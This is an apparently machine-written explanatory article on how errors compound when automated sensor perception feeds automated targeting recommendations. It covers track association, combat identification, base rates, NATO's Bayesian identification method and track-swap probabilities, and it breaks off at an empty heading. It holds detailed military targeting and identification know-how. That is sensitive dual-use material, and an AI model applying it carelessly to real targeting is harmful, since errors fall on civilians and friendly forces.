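# How errors compound when automated perception feeds automated recommendation

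## The stages between a sensor reading and a recommendation

Automated perception uses sensors and software to detect, locate and identify objects. Automated recommendation uses software to propose an action based on that information. In some systems, including driverless cars and many air-defence and targeting systems, the output of perception goes straight into the software that recommends, without anyone looking at it first. An early mistake then becomes part of the data for every later stage.

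Military engineers have worked for decades on combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and what type it is. Mistakes can lead to friendly fire, which accounted for about 24 percent of American deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Combat Identification Systems*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put friendly fire's historical share of casualties at 10 to 20 percent.

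Anyone who builds or relies on such a chain has reason to ask how the errors of its separate stages combine, and which checks, placed where, reduce the end-to-end error. An end-to-end error is a wrong action or recommendation at the end of the chain, whichever stage caused it. For example, suppose a civilian cargo plane with a broken transponder (the radio that answers identification queries) is flying along a contested coast towards a warship. A hostile military aircraft is nearby, and a radar on the ship and another on land both cover that stretch of sky.

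### From an echo to a track

Detection turns raw signal into a list of contacts. The radar sends out pulses and measures the energy that comes back. Where that energy exceeds a set threshold, the software reports a contact with a position and a time. It discards everything below the threshold, and often also discards how narrowly each contact cleared it. A miss is a real object that the system fails to report, and a false alarm is a report with no such object behind it, perhaps caused by an echo from waves or a flock of birds. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

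Identification involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. A miss is a hostile aircraft that the system fails to label hostile, and a false alarm is a friendly or civilian aircraft that it labels hostile. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) illustrates the extremes with two trivial rules. A system that never declares anything hostile will cause no friendly fire, and one that always does will let no enemy through. Commanders want neither extreme. As the Defense Science Board pointed out, an enemy left alone also kills people, so the rules that minimise friendly fire usually don't minimise total casualties.

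Tracking software combines successive contacts into a track, which is a running record of one object's position and movement. It estimates the aircraft's course and speed from recent contacts, predicts its position at the next sweep, and corrects the estimate when a new contact arrives. It outputs a track number with a position, a heading, a speed and perhaps an altitude, but usually does not pass on the individual readings. If the cargo plane passes behind a headland, its track may lapse. In that case, the software will open a new track without the earlier history when the plane reappears.

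All of this depends on association, which means deciding which reading belongs to which track, or which two tracks are the same object. The ship's radar has to match each new contact to the right aircraft, and the network has to identify the ship's track and the land radar's track as the same cargo plane. Association takes in contacts and tracks and outputs pairings. It discards the rejected pairings, even when they were almost as likely as the ones it chose. The typical error is misassociation, which joins a reading, label or track to the wrong object.

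Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, gives the standard example. Two tracks, one clearly identified as an adversary and the other as a civilian, cross and separate, and afterwards it is unclear which is which. Farrell argues that the software should then give both tracks the blended identity until new evidence arrives. If that evidence shows one aircraft to be civilian, the other must be the adversary. This deduction depends on both original identifications being correct and on no third aircraft having been nearby. An operator who has no record of the crossing may assume that old evidence still belongs to the track they are looking at, and Farrell warns that the decision could then be "catastrophically erroneous".

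Gaps in tracking cause a related problem. Track stitching joins a new track to one that the system dropped earlier, and the new track inherits the old one's point of origin, past behaviour and even assessed intent. This history is useful if both tracks belong to the same aircraft, but a wrong join can give a cargo plane the history of a hostile aircraft, and the plane's current position and speed may not reveal the mistake.

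### From a track to an identity

The identification stage labels a track using the evidence attached to it. The best-known source of evidence is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly craft answer automatically. An encrypted version, Mode 5, securely identifies friendly platforms that carry a transponder, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office. It cannot identify an enemy. An aircraft that does not answer is, in the words of the Defense Science Board, "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile", and the cargo plane does not answer because its transponder is broken.

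Silence can still be evidence of hostility. In an example with invented figures, Ralston assumes that 40 percent of friends and 90 percent of hostiles give no reply. With those figures, many of the silent objects will still be friends if most objects are friends. How much to trust a label therefore depends on the base rate, the share of all objects examined that are targets. In Ralston's analysis, the best declaration also depends on how serious each kind of error is, so the same sensor readings can justify different labels in different places.

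Other evidence of an aircraft's identity comes from visual sightings, flight behaviour, and radar techniques that recognise an aircraft type without its cooperation, for example by the way turning engine parts alter the echo. All of this evidence must be assigned to the right track. DOT&E's report for 2009 recorded false targets and track swapping in early tests of Mode 5, so a sound identification technique can still suffer from tracking errors.

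The output is less detailed than the evidence. Ralston uses five labels borrowed from a system in development for the US Navy's Aegis air-defence ships: hostile, unknown but assumed enemy, unknown after evaluation, unknown but assumed friend, and friend. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement. The three middle labels preserve some doubt, provided that the next stage treats them differently. A system that passes on only a label, without the probabilities behind it, has made a hard decision, and later stages cannot distinguish a 55 percent call from a 99 percent call.

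Fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate. It overlaps with identification, since the final label usually comes after the reports are combined. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005) gives the purpose as performance that no single sensor could practically reach. *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* (Peri, 2001) describes a testbed that adds features from identification sensors to tracks from networked radars. Sometimes the track pictures come from different platforms. *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues, 2006) covers the case where a ground radar sends its track picture to an intercepting missile that has its own.

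Ralston's example has only four hypothetical sources, with two or three possible readings each, but they can produce 54 different combinations. Many of these are contradictory, and a fusion rule has to resolve every one. A verbal rule might permit engagement only if a visual sighting or the radar's type recognition indicates a hostile and neither IFF nor the network indicates a friend. Such a rule is easy to remember but discards much of the information in the combined readings.

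Fusion tends to lose track of where each report came from. A "hostile" label on the data network may rest on an earlier reading by the same kind of sensor that the ship is now using, in which case the two reports agree because they share a source. Fusion can also hide disagreement. Farrell retells a well-known puzzle in which one doctor gives a patient a 99 percent chance of migraine and a 1 percent chance of stroke, while another gives 99 percent to allergies and 1 percent to stroke. Two standard methods of combining evidence return stroke with certainty, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allowed. This happens only if each doctor entirely rules out the other's preferred diagnosis, which is an extreme assumption, but software with a fixed list of aircraft types makes a similar one whenever it encounters a type not on the list.

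### From an identity to an action

The recommendation stage turns the assembled picture into a proposed action or a ranked list of targets. In naval combat this includes ranking threats, which Hammond, in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, calls a critical step between detection and engagement. Hammond argues that decision aids become more necessary as scenarios grow more complex and the time to analyse them stays short. The cargo plane reaches this stage as a few fields: unknown, assumed enemy, closing, low. The software may weigh those fields perfectly and still put the plane at the top of the list because the picture is wrong, or it may misjudge an accurate picture. An observer who sees only the ranked list cannot tell which has happened.

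Software of this kind is in wide use. US officials said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which fuses data and supports decisions, to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Every US regional command already used Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month a defence official described how a generative AI system might rank a list of targets and recommend which to strike first, with people vetting the result (Genetic Literacy Project, *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions*, 2026). A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April makes possible a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to documents that Bloomberg saw (Amoussou, *USA : le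 Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, 2026).

In the last stage, a person approves or refuses the recommendation. They can approve a wrong recommendation or refuse a right one, and a bare yes or no does not record why.

### Where a person stands in the chain

Military policy distinguishes three arrangements, mostly by what a person can do at the moment of engagement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives the American definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but the operator can step in and stop it. Other autonomous weapons need no further human input after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, roughly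 matches the first two to the popular phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

The hardware does not determine which arrangement applies. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, markets it as having an operator on the loop, but the operator reportedly makes the final decision on each target. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, could find and attack radar emitters unaided in the early 1990s. A retired American general described a simpler case to Schogol, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, in which a weapon fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects to the "loop" phrases because they suggest continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. It also notes that the Pentagon's directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

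These categories don't specify whether anyone looks at the output of perception before the recommendation software uses it. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may automatically acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator and prioritise the selected ones, as long as the operator keeps control over selection. A system can therefore have a human in the loop even if no one monitors the stages before approval. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers a separate recommendation program. Just Security makes a similar point about AI that advises on steps well before a weapon fires. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

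A checkpoint is a point in the chain where a person or separate system can examine an output and stop it. If there is a checkpoint between identification and recommendation, an operator can look at the cargo plane's track history, notice the gap behind the headland and change the label, so that every later stage works from the corrected one. *Overview of Dempster-Shafer and Belief Function Tracking Methods* (Blasch, Dezert and Pannetier, 2013) places a person in roughly this position, as one possible "sensor manager" who combines track and classification to identify the right target. An operator at the end of the chain sees the same plane as a ranked threat with a proposed response. Refusing the strike saves the plane this time, but unless someone also repairs the track, the false history stays in the system and can produce the same recommendation a minute later.

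An operator at the end who can open the underlying data, and has time to read it, may do as well as one in the middle. The directive does require data sources that relevant personnel can audit. It is less certain that the operator will have time to read them. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outrun people's ability to authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A checkpoint in the middle adds work, because the person there must look at every doubtful track, including the many that would never have led to a recommendation. In 1996 the Defense Science Board judged that merging identification reports was becoming an excessive burden on people, and urged automation for that reason.

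### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can show exactly how errors combine under stated assumptions, such as that two sensors fail independently, but not whether real sensors meet those assumptions. Simulations of tracking and fusion relax some of the assumptions, and researchers can count every misassociation because they know the simulated truth. However, the simulated aircraft behave as the programmer chose. Tests of AI systems measure error rates in working software, but those rates may not apply where real targets are much rarer than in the test.

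Experiments can test whether people catch a bad recommendation, varying one thing at a time, such as when the advice appears. However, the participants are often volunteers, and no lives depend on their answers. Accident investigations, such as those into the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, can show how faults in several stages combined in a real system under pressure. They cannot show how often such faults cause harm, because faults that do no harm are rarely investigated. The record of AI-assisted targeting, which includes disputes over what part AI played in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, comes closest to the chain described here. But much of it reaches the public through officials and journalists, without the system logs that would show which stage went wrong.

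## What probability theory says about chained stages and rare targets

People often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the success rates of its stages. If five stages are each right 95 percent of the time, the chain is right about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a success rate of about 60 percent for an AI agent doing a ten-step task at 95 percent per step. A guest on Democracy Now! applied the idea to military targeting in August 2026, describing a series of algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws and each building on the others.

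Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace the product rule to Germany's V-1 missile. The first ten V-1s reportedly all failed, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser worked out that if a system works only when every component works, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities, so a missile with many good parts can still be unreliable. Høyland and Rausand add that the rule is valid "under special assumptions". For a chain of software stages, the assumptions are that the stages err independently, any error ruins the result, and no later stage repairs it.

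### Where the product rule goes wrong

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves limits on a chain's reliability that hold whether or not the stages' errors are independent, as long as one error is enough to spoil the result. The chain can't be more reliable than its weakest stage, and its failure rate can't exceed the sum of the stages' failure rates. A chain of five stages, each right 95 percent of the time, is therefore right between 75 and 95 percent of the time. It is right 75 percent of the time if no two stages ever fail on the same aircraft, and 95 percent if all five always fail together. The product rule, which assumes independent errors, gives 77 percent, so a chain whose errors tend to coincide is more reliable than the rule predicts.

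Those limits apply to success rates measured inside the chain. Engineers often test each stage separately on inputs they prepared themselves, and a stage may do worse on what the previous stage gives it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of multi-step reasoning by language models, addresses this by using conditional success rates, meaning the chance that a stage succeeds given that every earlier stage did. The product of those rates is exactly the chance that every stage succeeds, even if the errors are related, but engineers have to measure each stage inside the chain.

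*Planner-as-Router* (2026) compared the product rule's predictions with the actual success rates of workflows in which several language models each do one step. For one way of assigning models to steps, the rule predicted 77.5 percent and the actual rate was 25 percent. For another, it predicted 43.1 percent and the actual rate was 27.8 percent. The paper attributes such gaps to correlated failures, but correlation can't explain the larger one. Errors that coincide raise the success rate, and Aksu's lower limit is well above 25 percent. More likely, the models did worse on one another's output than on the test inputs, or the 21 tasks used to measure each model's standalone success rate were unrepresentative.

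The rule can also be much too pessimistic. *CodeWalk* (2026) chains programming problems and asks how the whole program's running time grows with the size of its input. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 68.8 percent of the questions correctly with one stage and 35 percent with ten, where the product rule predicts about 2 percent. It probably beat the rule because the slowest stage often determines the answer, so a mistake about a quick stage does no harm. The rule was too optimistic for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which fell from 53.8 percent with one stage to 3.8 percent with two, where the rule predicts 29 percent. This was almost entirely because it ran out of time.

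### Keeping different errors apart

The product rule has a more basic weakness: it gives each stage a single success rate, so labelling a cargo plane hostile counts the same as overlooking an enemy. A confusion matrix separates these errors by giving the probability of each output for each true identity in a table. Ralston assumed that 40 percent of friends and 90 percent of hostiles don't answer IFF, and those figures are one row of such a table.

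Suppose the identification stage outputs either "hostile" or "friendly", and the recommendation stage then either proposes engagement or does not. A friendly aircraft can become a proposed target in two ways. Identification may label it hostile, and the recommendation stage may act on the label. Or identification may label it correctly, and the recommendation stage may propose engagement anyway. To get the total probability, multiply along each route and add the results:

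P(engage | friendly) = P("hostile" | friendly) × P(engage | "hostile") + P("friendly" | friendly) × P(engage | "friendly")

Doing this for every pair of true identity and final output is the same as multiplying the two matrices, and the method extends to any number of stages and labels. It also accounts for errors that a later stage happens to undo, which the product rule counts as failures.

The calculation is valid if the recommendation depends on the aircraft's true identity only through the label. This condition fails if both stages make more errors on the same aircraft. For example, identification may often mislabel distant aircraft, and the recommendation software, which receives the range as well as the label, may also make more mistakes at long range. Multiplying the average matrices then gives the wrong answer. Engineers can fix this by doing the calculation separately for near and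 distant aircraft and weighting the results by how many there are of each. In practice they may also have to separate aircraft by weather, altitude and type, and they soon run out of test data to estimate the matrices for each group.

### When almost everything is friendly

Precision is the share of objects labelled hostile that really are hostile. It depends on the detection rate (the share of hostile objects that the stage labels hostile), on the false-hostile rate (the share of non-hostile objects that it labels hostile) and on the base rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

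precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-hostile rate)

Suppose a classification stage processes 4,000 friendly aircraft and one hostile one, about the ratio of friendly to enemy objects that Patriot batteries faced over Iraq in 2003. If its detection rate is 0.99 and its false-hostile rate is 0.001, it will on average label 0.99 hostile aircraft and 4 friendly ones as hostile. Its precision is 0.99 / 4.99, or about 20 percent, so about four out of five "hostile" labels are wrong even though the stage classifies 99.9 percent of aircraft correctly.

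The recommendation stage in this example uses only the label. It proposes engagement for 95 percent of aircraft labelled hostile and 0.1 percent of those labelled friendly. By the formula for the two routes, the chance that it proposes engagement is about 0.94 for the hostile aircraft and 0.00195 for each friendly one.

| Average number of aircraft | Hostile (of 1) | Friendly (of 4,000) | Precision |
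|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "hostile" | 0.99 | 4.0 | about 20% |
| Proposed for engagement | 0.94 | 7.8 | about 11% |

The chain handles 99.8 percent of aircraft correctly, roughly what the product rule predicts, but almost nine in ten of its proposals to engage are wrong.

Slightly more than half of the false proposals concern aircraft that the identification stage labelled correctly. The recommendation stage makes a mistake on only one friendly label in a thousand, but it processes almost 4,000 of them. A designer who looked only at misidentification would miss these false proposals.

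For the identification stage to reach 99 percent precision, its false-hostile rate would have to fall to about 2.5 in a million, 400 times lower than in the example. To be 95 percent confident that a system meets this standard, testers would need to see it label about 1.2 million independent friendly cases without a mistake. If the recommendation stage stayed the same, this improvement would raise precision at the end of the chain only from 11 to 19 percent, because the software would still propose engaging about four correctly labelled friends.

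The same calculation is easier in odds. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the object is hostile than if it is not. The "hostile" label has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4,000 by 990 gives odds of 990 to 4,000, which is again a probability of about 20 percent. Aksu bases a theory of checking on the same step, with each independent check multiplying the odds by its own likelihood ratio. Reaching 99 percent precision from odds of 1 to 4,000 would require a combined ratio of 396,000.

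### Choosing when to declare "hostile"

An identification stage's false-hostile rate depends on how strong designers require the evidence to be before the software declares an aircraft hostile. In Ralston's example with four hypothetical sources, the evidence is strongest when the aircraft does not answer IFF and the visual sighting, the radar's type recognition and the data network all indicate that it is hostile. With the example's invented performance figures, these four results have likelihood ratios of 2.25, 5, 6 and 4. If the sources err independently, the combined ratio is their product, 270.

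Ralston ranks all 54 combinations of readings in this way. A complete rule marks each combination as hostile or not, so about 10^16 rules are possible. Only 55 are worth considering, and each marks as hostile every combination above some cutoff in the ranking. Any other rule catches fewer enemies for the same risk to friends, or puts more friends at risk to catch the same number of enemies.

The best stopping point depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error. Ralston shows that expected cost is lowest if the software declares an aircraft hostile when

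likelihood ratio > (friends / hostiles) × (added cost of declaring a friend hostile / cost avoided by declaring an enemy hostile)

Both costs are relative to the next label down, "unknown but assumed enemy". The report's illustrative costs have a ratio of nine, so if there are also nine friends for every hostile, the threshold is 81. Some combinations exceed it, but at that threshold the software declares only 13 percent of true hostiles hostile and labels another 65 percent "assumed enemy". It declares 0.06 percent of friends hostile. These figures give a precision of about 96 percent.

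Ralston says that several days of a successful air campaign could leave 99 friends for every hostile, which would raise the threshold to 891. The strongest evidence available reaches 270, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is never to declare anything hostile. With 4,000 friends for every hostile and the same losses from errors, the threshold would be 36,000, and the identification stage in the worked example, with its ratio of 990, would not be good enough for this purpose.

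In all of these cases, the rule is to declare an aircraft hostile only if the chance that it is hostile exceeds 90 percent. As enemies become rarer, it takes more evidence to reach that threshold. The threshold itself would change if the two possible errors, declaring a friend hostile and labelling an enemy "friend", were weighted differently. When Ralston assumes equal numbers of friends and hostiles and treats the two errors as equally bad, many more combinations lead to a "hostile" declaration.

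Commanders may prefer a fixed limit on errors to an estimate of the harm they do. Ralston considers a rule that lets the system label fewer than 1 percent of friends "hostile" and fewer than 1 percent of hostiles "friend". Even mediocre sensors can meet those limits, but the system then leaves a large fraction of aircraft undeclared. Because the first limit applies to the share of friends mislabeled, false "hostile" labels can still far outnumber correct ones. One percent of 4,000 friends is 40 aircraft, against at most one correct "hostile" label.

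More sources of information help if they are independent. Ralston adds three: compliance with airspace rules, point of origin and observed hostile acts. With the threshold set to catch half of the hostiles, the share of friends declared hostile falls from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If friends outnumber hostiles 4,000 to one, that would still mean 16 friends declared hostile for every hostile caught.

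The ranking depends only on how the sensors perform, and the threshold depends only on base rates and costs, so a commander could change the threshold without retesting any sensor. Ralston expects sensor performance to be the hardest of these to estimate, because it varies with range, altitude and the angle of view. The costs will always be partly a matter of judgement.

### NATO's method and its priors

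NATO's standard for this kind of calculation, *STANAG 4162* (2009, since replaced by a later edition), defines an "identification data combining process". Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* explains the process step by step and extends it to additional sensors in systems built by Airbus.

Suppose the ship gets no answer to its IFF query from the cargo plane. The software assigns this result to a track. It then looks up how often the sensor gets no answer from an aircraft with a working friendly transponder and from an aircraft without one. These two probabilities form a likelihood vector, which at this point concerns only the transponder because that is all the sensor can detect.

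A second table, the mapping matrix, gives the proportion of own, enemy and non-aligned aircraft, civil and military, that have a working friendly transponder. As before, the software multiplies the likelihood vector by this matrix, here to find how probable the silence is for each category of aircraft. Other tables convert evidence from radar, cameras and other sources to the same categories, so the software can multiply all the results together. That step assumes that the sources err independently, and the 2009 edition has a chapter on handling dependencies.

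Bayes' rule then combines the evidence with the base rate (the "force mix ratio" in the standard) to give a probability for each category. The software uses a loss table, which lists the loss from giving each label to each category of aircraft, and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss. Separate loss tables apply when, for example, the alert level rises or an aircraft enters a self-defence zone.

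A base rate used this way is called a prior probability, or prior, because it is the probability before any evidence about the particular aircraft. If the prior comes from a different situation, the output can be badly wrong even when every sensor works as expected. Suppose the force mix ratio comes from an exercise with nine friends for every enemy. A label with a likelihood ratio of 990 then gives odds of 110 to 1, and the screen shows a 99 percent probability that the aircraft is hostile. If there are really 4,000 friends for every enemy, the correct figure is 20 percent, but no single reading would reveal the mistake.

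Stroscher and Schneider were more reassuring in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*. They built a prototype of the process for a German air-surveillance centre and judged the effect of imprecise priors satisfactory, though they gave no figures. Their judgement is plausible for small errors. A prior that is wrong by a factor of two changes the odds by a factor of two, and several good sensors can outweigh that. An error as large as the difference between nine and 4,000, a factor of more than 400, is much harder to outweigh.

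The mapping matrix can also go out of date. If civilian crews start switching off their transponders near a war zone, a matrix based on peacetime data will overstate how strongly a missing transponder signal indicates an enemy.

The process does alert the operator when the evidence strongly favours a category that the force mix ratio makes very unlikely. But if hostile aircraft are rare, every correct "hostile" identification conflicts with the ratio in this way, so the operator would get the alert for both the one real enemy and the misidentified friends.

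Neural networks can introduce an unintended prior. Bodenmüller's system uses an image classifier's probabilities as likelihoods in its fusion step, but a typical classifier's probabilities reflect how common each class was in its training data. Unless the classes were equally common, the software should first divide each probability by the class's frequency in that data, and Bodenmüller describes no such step. Developers often give rare classes extra weight in training, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out for medical data, so the class proportions in training are unlikely to match those in the field.

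If only the base rate has changed, the user can correct for it by multiplying the classifier's odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones. But the corrected figure is only as good as the original. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the score stays the same size in log odds, although it may grow or shrink as a probability. Suppose a classifier doubles the true odds. In a test with equal numbers of friends and hostiles, it might report 99.95 percent where 99.90 is correct, and nobody would notice. With 4,000 friends for every hostile, the same error turns 20 percent into 33.

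The correction also can't bring back an option that the classifier has ruled out. If the classifier gives "cargo plane" a probability of zero, it stays at zero however the force mix is adjusted. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) makes this point about a method that estimates the new base rates from unlabelled data.

### What a label leaves out

So far the recommendation stage has received the same label for every "hostile" case. Suppose the 990-to-1 evidence is a mixture of strong and weak readings. Half of the correct "hostile" labels come from strong readings, which one friend in 100,000 produces. The other half come from weak readings, which 99 friends in 100,000 produce. The overall detection rate and false-hostile rate are unchanged.

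With 4,000 friendly aircraft and one hostile, an aircraft has a 93 percent chance of being hostile after a strong reading and an 11 percent chance after a weak one. If the identification stage passes on the likelihood ratio, the recommendation stage can propose engagement for strong readings only. It will miss half of the hostile aircraft, but about 93 percent of its proposals will be right. If it receives only the word "hostile", it has to assign a 20 percent chance to both kinds of reading.

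According to Bodenmüller, the military data links Link 16 and Link 22 carry final identifications, and the receiving system can't assess the basis for them. The NATO process therefore exchanges likelihood vectors. Stroscher and Schneider note that this needs little bandwidth, because both systems can store the vector for each possible sensor output in advance. But for many sensors, Bodenmüller writes, association comes before the likelihood vectors and ends in a final yes or no about whether a reading belongs to a track.

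Probabilities are useful only if they are roughly right. A label known from realistic trials to be correct 20 percent of the time is a better guide than a reported probability of 99 percent from an overconfident classifier. It is best to pass on the detailed evidence and measure how often it turns out to be correct.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits how much information each stage can pass on. Suppose that a label depends on an aircraft's true identity only through the sensor data, and that the recommendation depends on that identity only through the label. Then the label can't contain more information about the identity than the sensor data does, and the recommendation can't contain more than the label does, however sophisticated the later software is.

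In the worked example, a "hostile" label multiplies the odds by 990. A proposal to engage can follow either a "hostile" or a "friendly" label, so it can't multiply the odds by more than that. The recommendation stage reduces the figure to about 483. A perfect stage would keep it at 990, for a precision of 20 percent. No software that reads only this label can do better, whether it is a simple rule or a very capable AI model.

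Fresh data, such as a new radar reading, a visual sighting or a reply on another radio channel, can get past the limit because it provides information that was never in the label. To raise the probability from 20 to 99 percent, the new evidence would need to be independent of the old and have a likelihood ratio of about 400. Looking at the same label again adds no information, and a repeated report may not add any either. Going back to the original sensor data can help, because the identification stage discarded some of it.

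*Bayesian combination operators* (Grandin, 2006) describes the same limit for sensor fusion. No method that combines results later can outperform combining the signals before any sensor has made its own decision. Reaching this maximum requires the model's assumptions to be known with certainty. In Peri's simulations, a Bayesian classifier performed well when its settings matched the simulated targets' behavior and worse when they did not. In one of the mismatched cases, a method based on different rules for combining evidence did better. Keeping all the data preserves the chance of a good decision, but the next stage still has to use the data properly.

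### Where errors disappear

Some errors don't affect the final recommendation. Mistaking one type of airliner for another makes no difference if the software recommends the same action for both. In the worked example, the recommendation stage ignores 5 percent of "hostile" labels. By chance, this corrects a few cases where friends were labeled hostile, but it also misses some real enemies.

For numerical quantities such as position, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a more precise rule. The error after each stage is at most the stage's own error plus the inherited error multiplied by a magnification factor. Suppose every stage adds up to 100 metres of error. If each stage also halves the error it inherits, the total never exceeds 200 metres, however long the chain. If each stage doubles the inherited error instead, the total can reach 3,100 metres after five stages.

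A product is the same in any order, so the product rule does not support the conclusion that *Cognitive Cells* (2026) draws from it, that early stages dominate the result. Early errors dominate if later stages magnify them, but the last few stages matter more if later stages shrink those errors.

A hard boundary can undo this kind of damping. Suppose the recommendation software treats aircraft inside an approved air corridor as low risk and those outside it as suspicious. A position error of 100 metres has no effect on the recommendation for a plane in the middle of the corridor, but it can reverse the recommendation for a plane 50 metres from the edge.

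Later stages can also be designed to repair errors. *Cognitive Cells* proposes a vote among several checkers every few steps. This can keep errors from building up over a chain of any length if the vote is wrong less often than the steps it corrects. But the base-rate problem applies to checkers as well. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* compares the errors a checker repairs with the correct results it spoils. If 99.9 percent of labels are right, there are 999 correct labels for every wrong one. Even a checker that repairs every error will lower the overall success rate if it spoils more than one correct label in 999.

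Tracking corrects some errors, because an error in one position reading fades as new readings arrive. But the cargo plane's label may rest on a single piece of evidence from several minutes ago, and new position readings won't correct the label if it is wrong.

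## Track association errors: analysis and simulation

A label can be right when the identification stage assigns it and wrong a minute later. Suppose an operator on the ship sees the hostile aircraft through a camera and labels track 12 "hostile", while the cargo plane flies nearby as track 15. The label stays with the track, which follows whichever readings the software adds to it. When the two aircraft pass close to each other, the software may add the cargo plane's next reading to track 12 and the hostile aircraft's to track 15. If this continues, track 12 will follow the cargo plane but keep its "hostile" label and history of hostile behaviour. Both tracks will look smooth on the screen, and both labels will have come from good evidence.

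An identity swap like this moves a "hostile" label from an enemy to a friend without changing the number of such labels, so a test that scores the identification stage at the moment of labelling will miss it.

### How often a track takes the wrong reading

Mori, Chang and colleagues derived a short formula for this risk in *Tracking Performance Evaluation* (1988). They were working for MIT Lincoln Laboratory on ballistic missile defence, where a sensor has to follow many closely spaced objects and can classify each one only after several readings.

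Let σ be the standard deviation, in each direction, of the difference between an object's predicted position and its reading at the next scan. σ includes errors in both the prediction and the reading. The software pairs predictions with readings so as to minimize the sum of the squared distances between them.

With two objects, the software makes a mistake when the swapped pairing happens to have the smaller total. If the predictions are a distance d apart, the probability of this is

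P(swap) = Φ(−d / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a swap is 24 percent when the predictions are one σ apart, 8 percent at two and 0.2 percent at four.

Now suppose the second object is equally likely to be anywhere in a large disk of radius r. Averaged over the disk, the chance of a swap is σ²/r², which is the area of a circle of radius σ divided by the area of the disk. The average risk is the same as if a neighbour inside the small circle always caused a swap and a neighbour outside it never did. If objects are scattered at random with density β, the expected number of neighbours in the circle is πβσ², and the chance that there are none is

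P(correct association) = exp(−πβσ²)

The derivation leaves out exchanges among three or more objects. It also assumes that every object produces exactly one reading and that σ is the same for all objects.

False alarms add to the risk. If their density is β_FA, the formula becomes

P(correct association) = exp(−π(β + 2β_FA)σ²)

A false alarm counts twice as much as a real neighbour because assigning it to a track doesn't take a reading away from another track. Assigning a neighbour's reading to the wrong track leaves the neighbour's own track with a worse match, which raises the total that the software minimises.

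For a radar with a σ of 500 metres and one aircraft per 16 square kilometres, πβσ² is about 0.05, and each track gets the right reading 95 percent of the time. If false alarms are as common as aircraft, the figure falls to 86 percent. Doubling the prediction error without false alarms lowers it further, to 82 percent, because σ is squared. Prediction errors grow when the tracker predicts further ahead, so the cargo plane's track is more likely to get the wrong reading just after a few missed sweeps.

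Mori and colleagues tested the formula in simulation. In each run they scattered 100 tracks over a disk, generated 100 noisy readings, found the best pairing and compared it with the true one. They averaged 50 runs for each point on their graphs. They scored only the tracks in the inner part of the disk, since objects near the edge have fewer neighbours. The formula fitted well until the chance of a correct association fell to about 50 percent. Below 50 percent it underestimated that chance, but this matters little in practice because a tracker with so many errors is of little use.

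The simulations also supported the decision to ignore larger exchanges. The table compares the average number of exchanges of each size per run with the formula's prediction.

| πβσ² | Predicted correct | Two-way swaps | Three-way | Four-way or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 9.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
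| 1 | 37% | 10.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14% | 7.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |

At low densities, nearly every error consists of two neighbouring objects swapping labels. In crowded conditions, labels can get mixed up among a larger group of objects, and correcting one track then leaves several others wrong.

Association errors depend on the density of objects close to the track. Another test bunched 20 objects around a centre, and the formula still worked when it used the local density. An average over a whole region can therefore hide the risk to two aircraft in the same narrow corridor.

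### From one scan to ten

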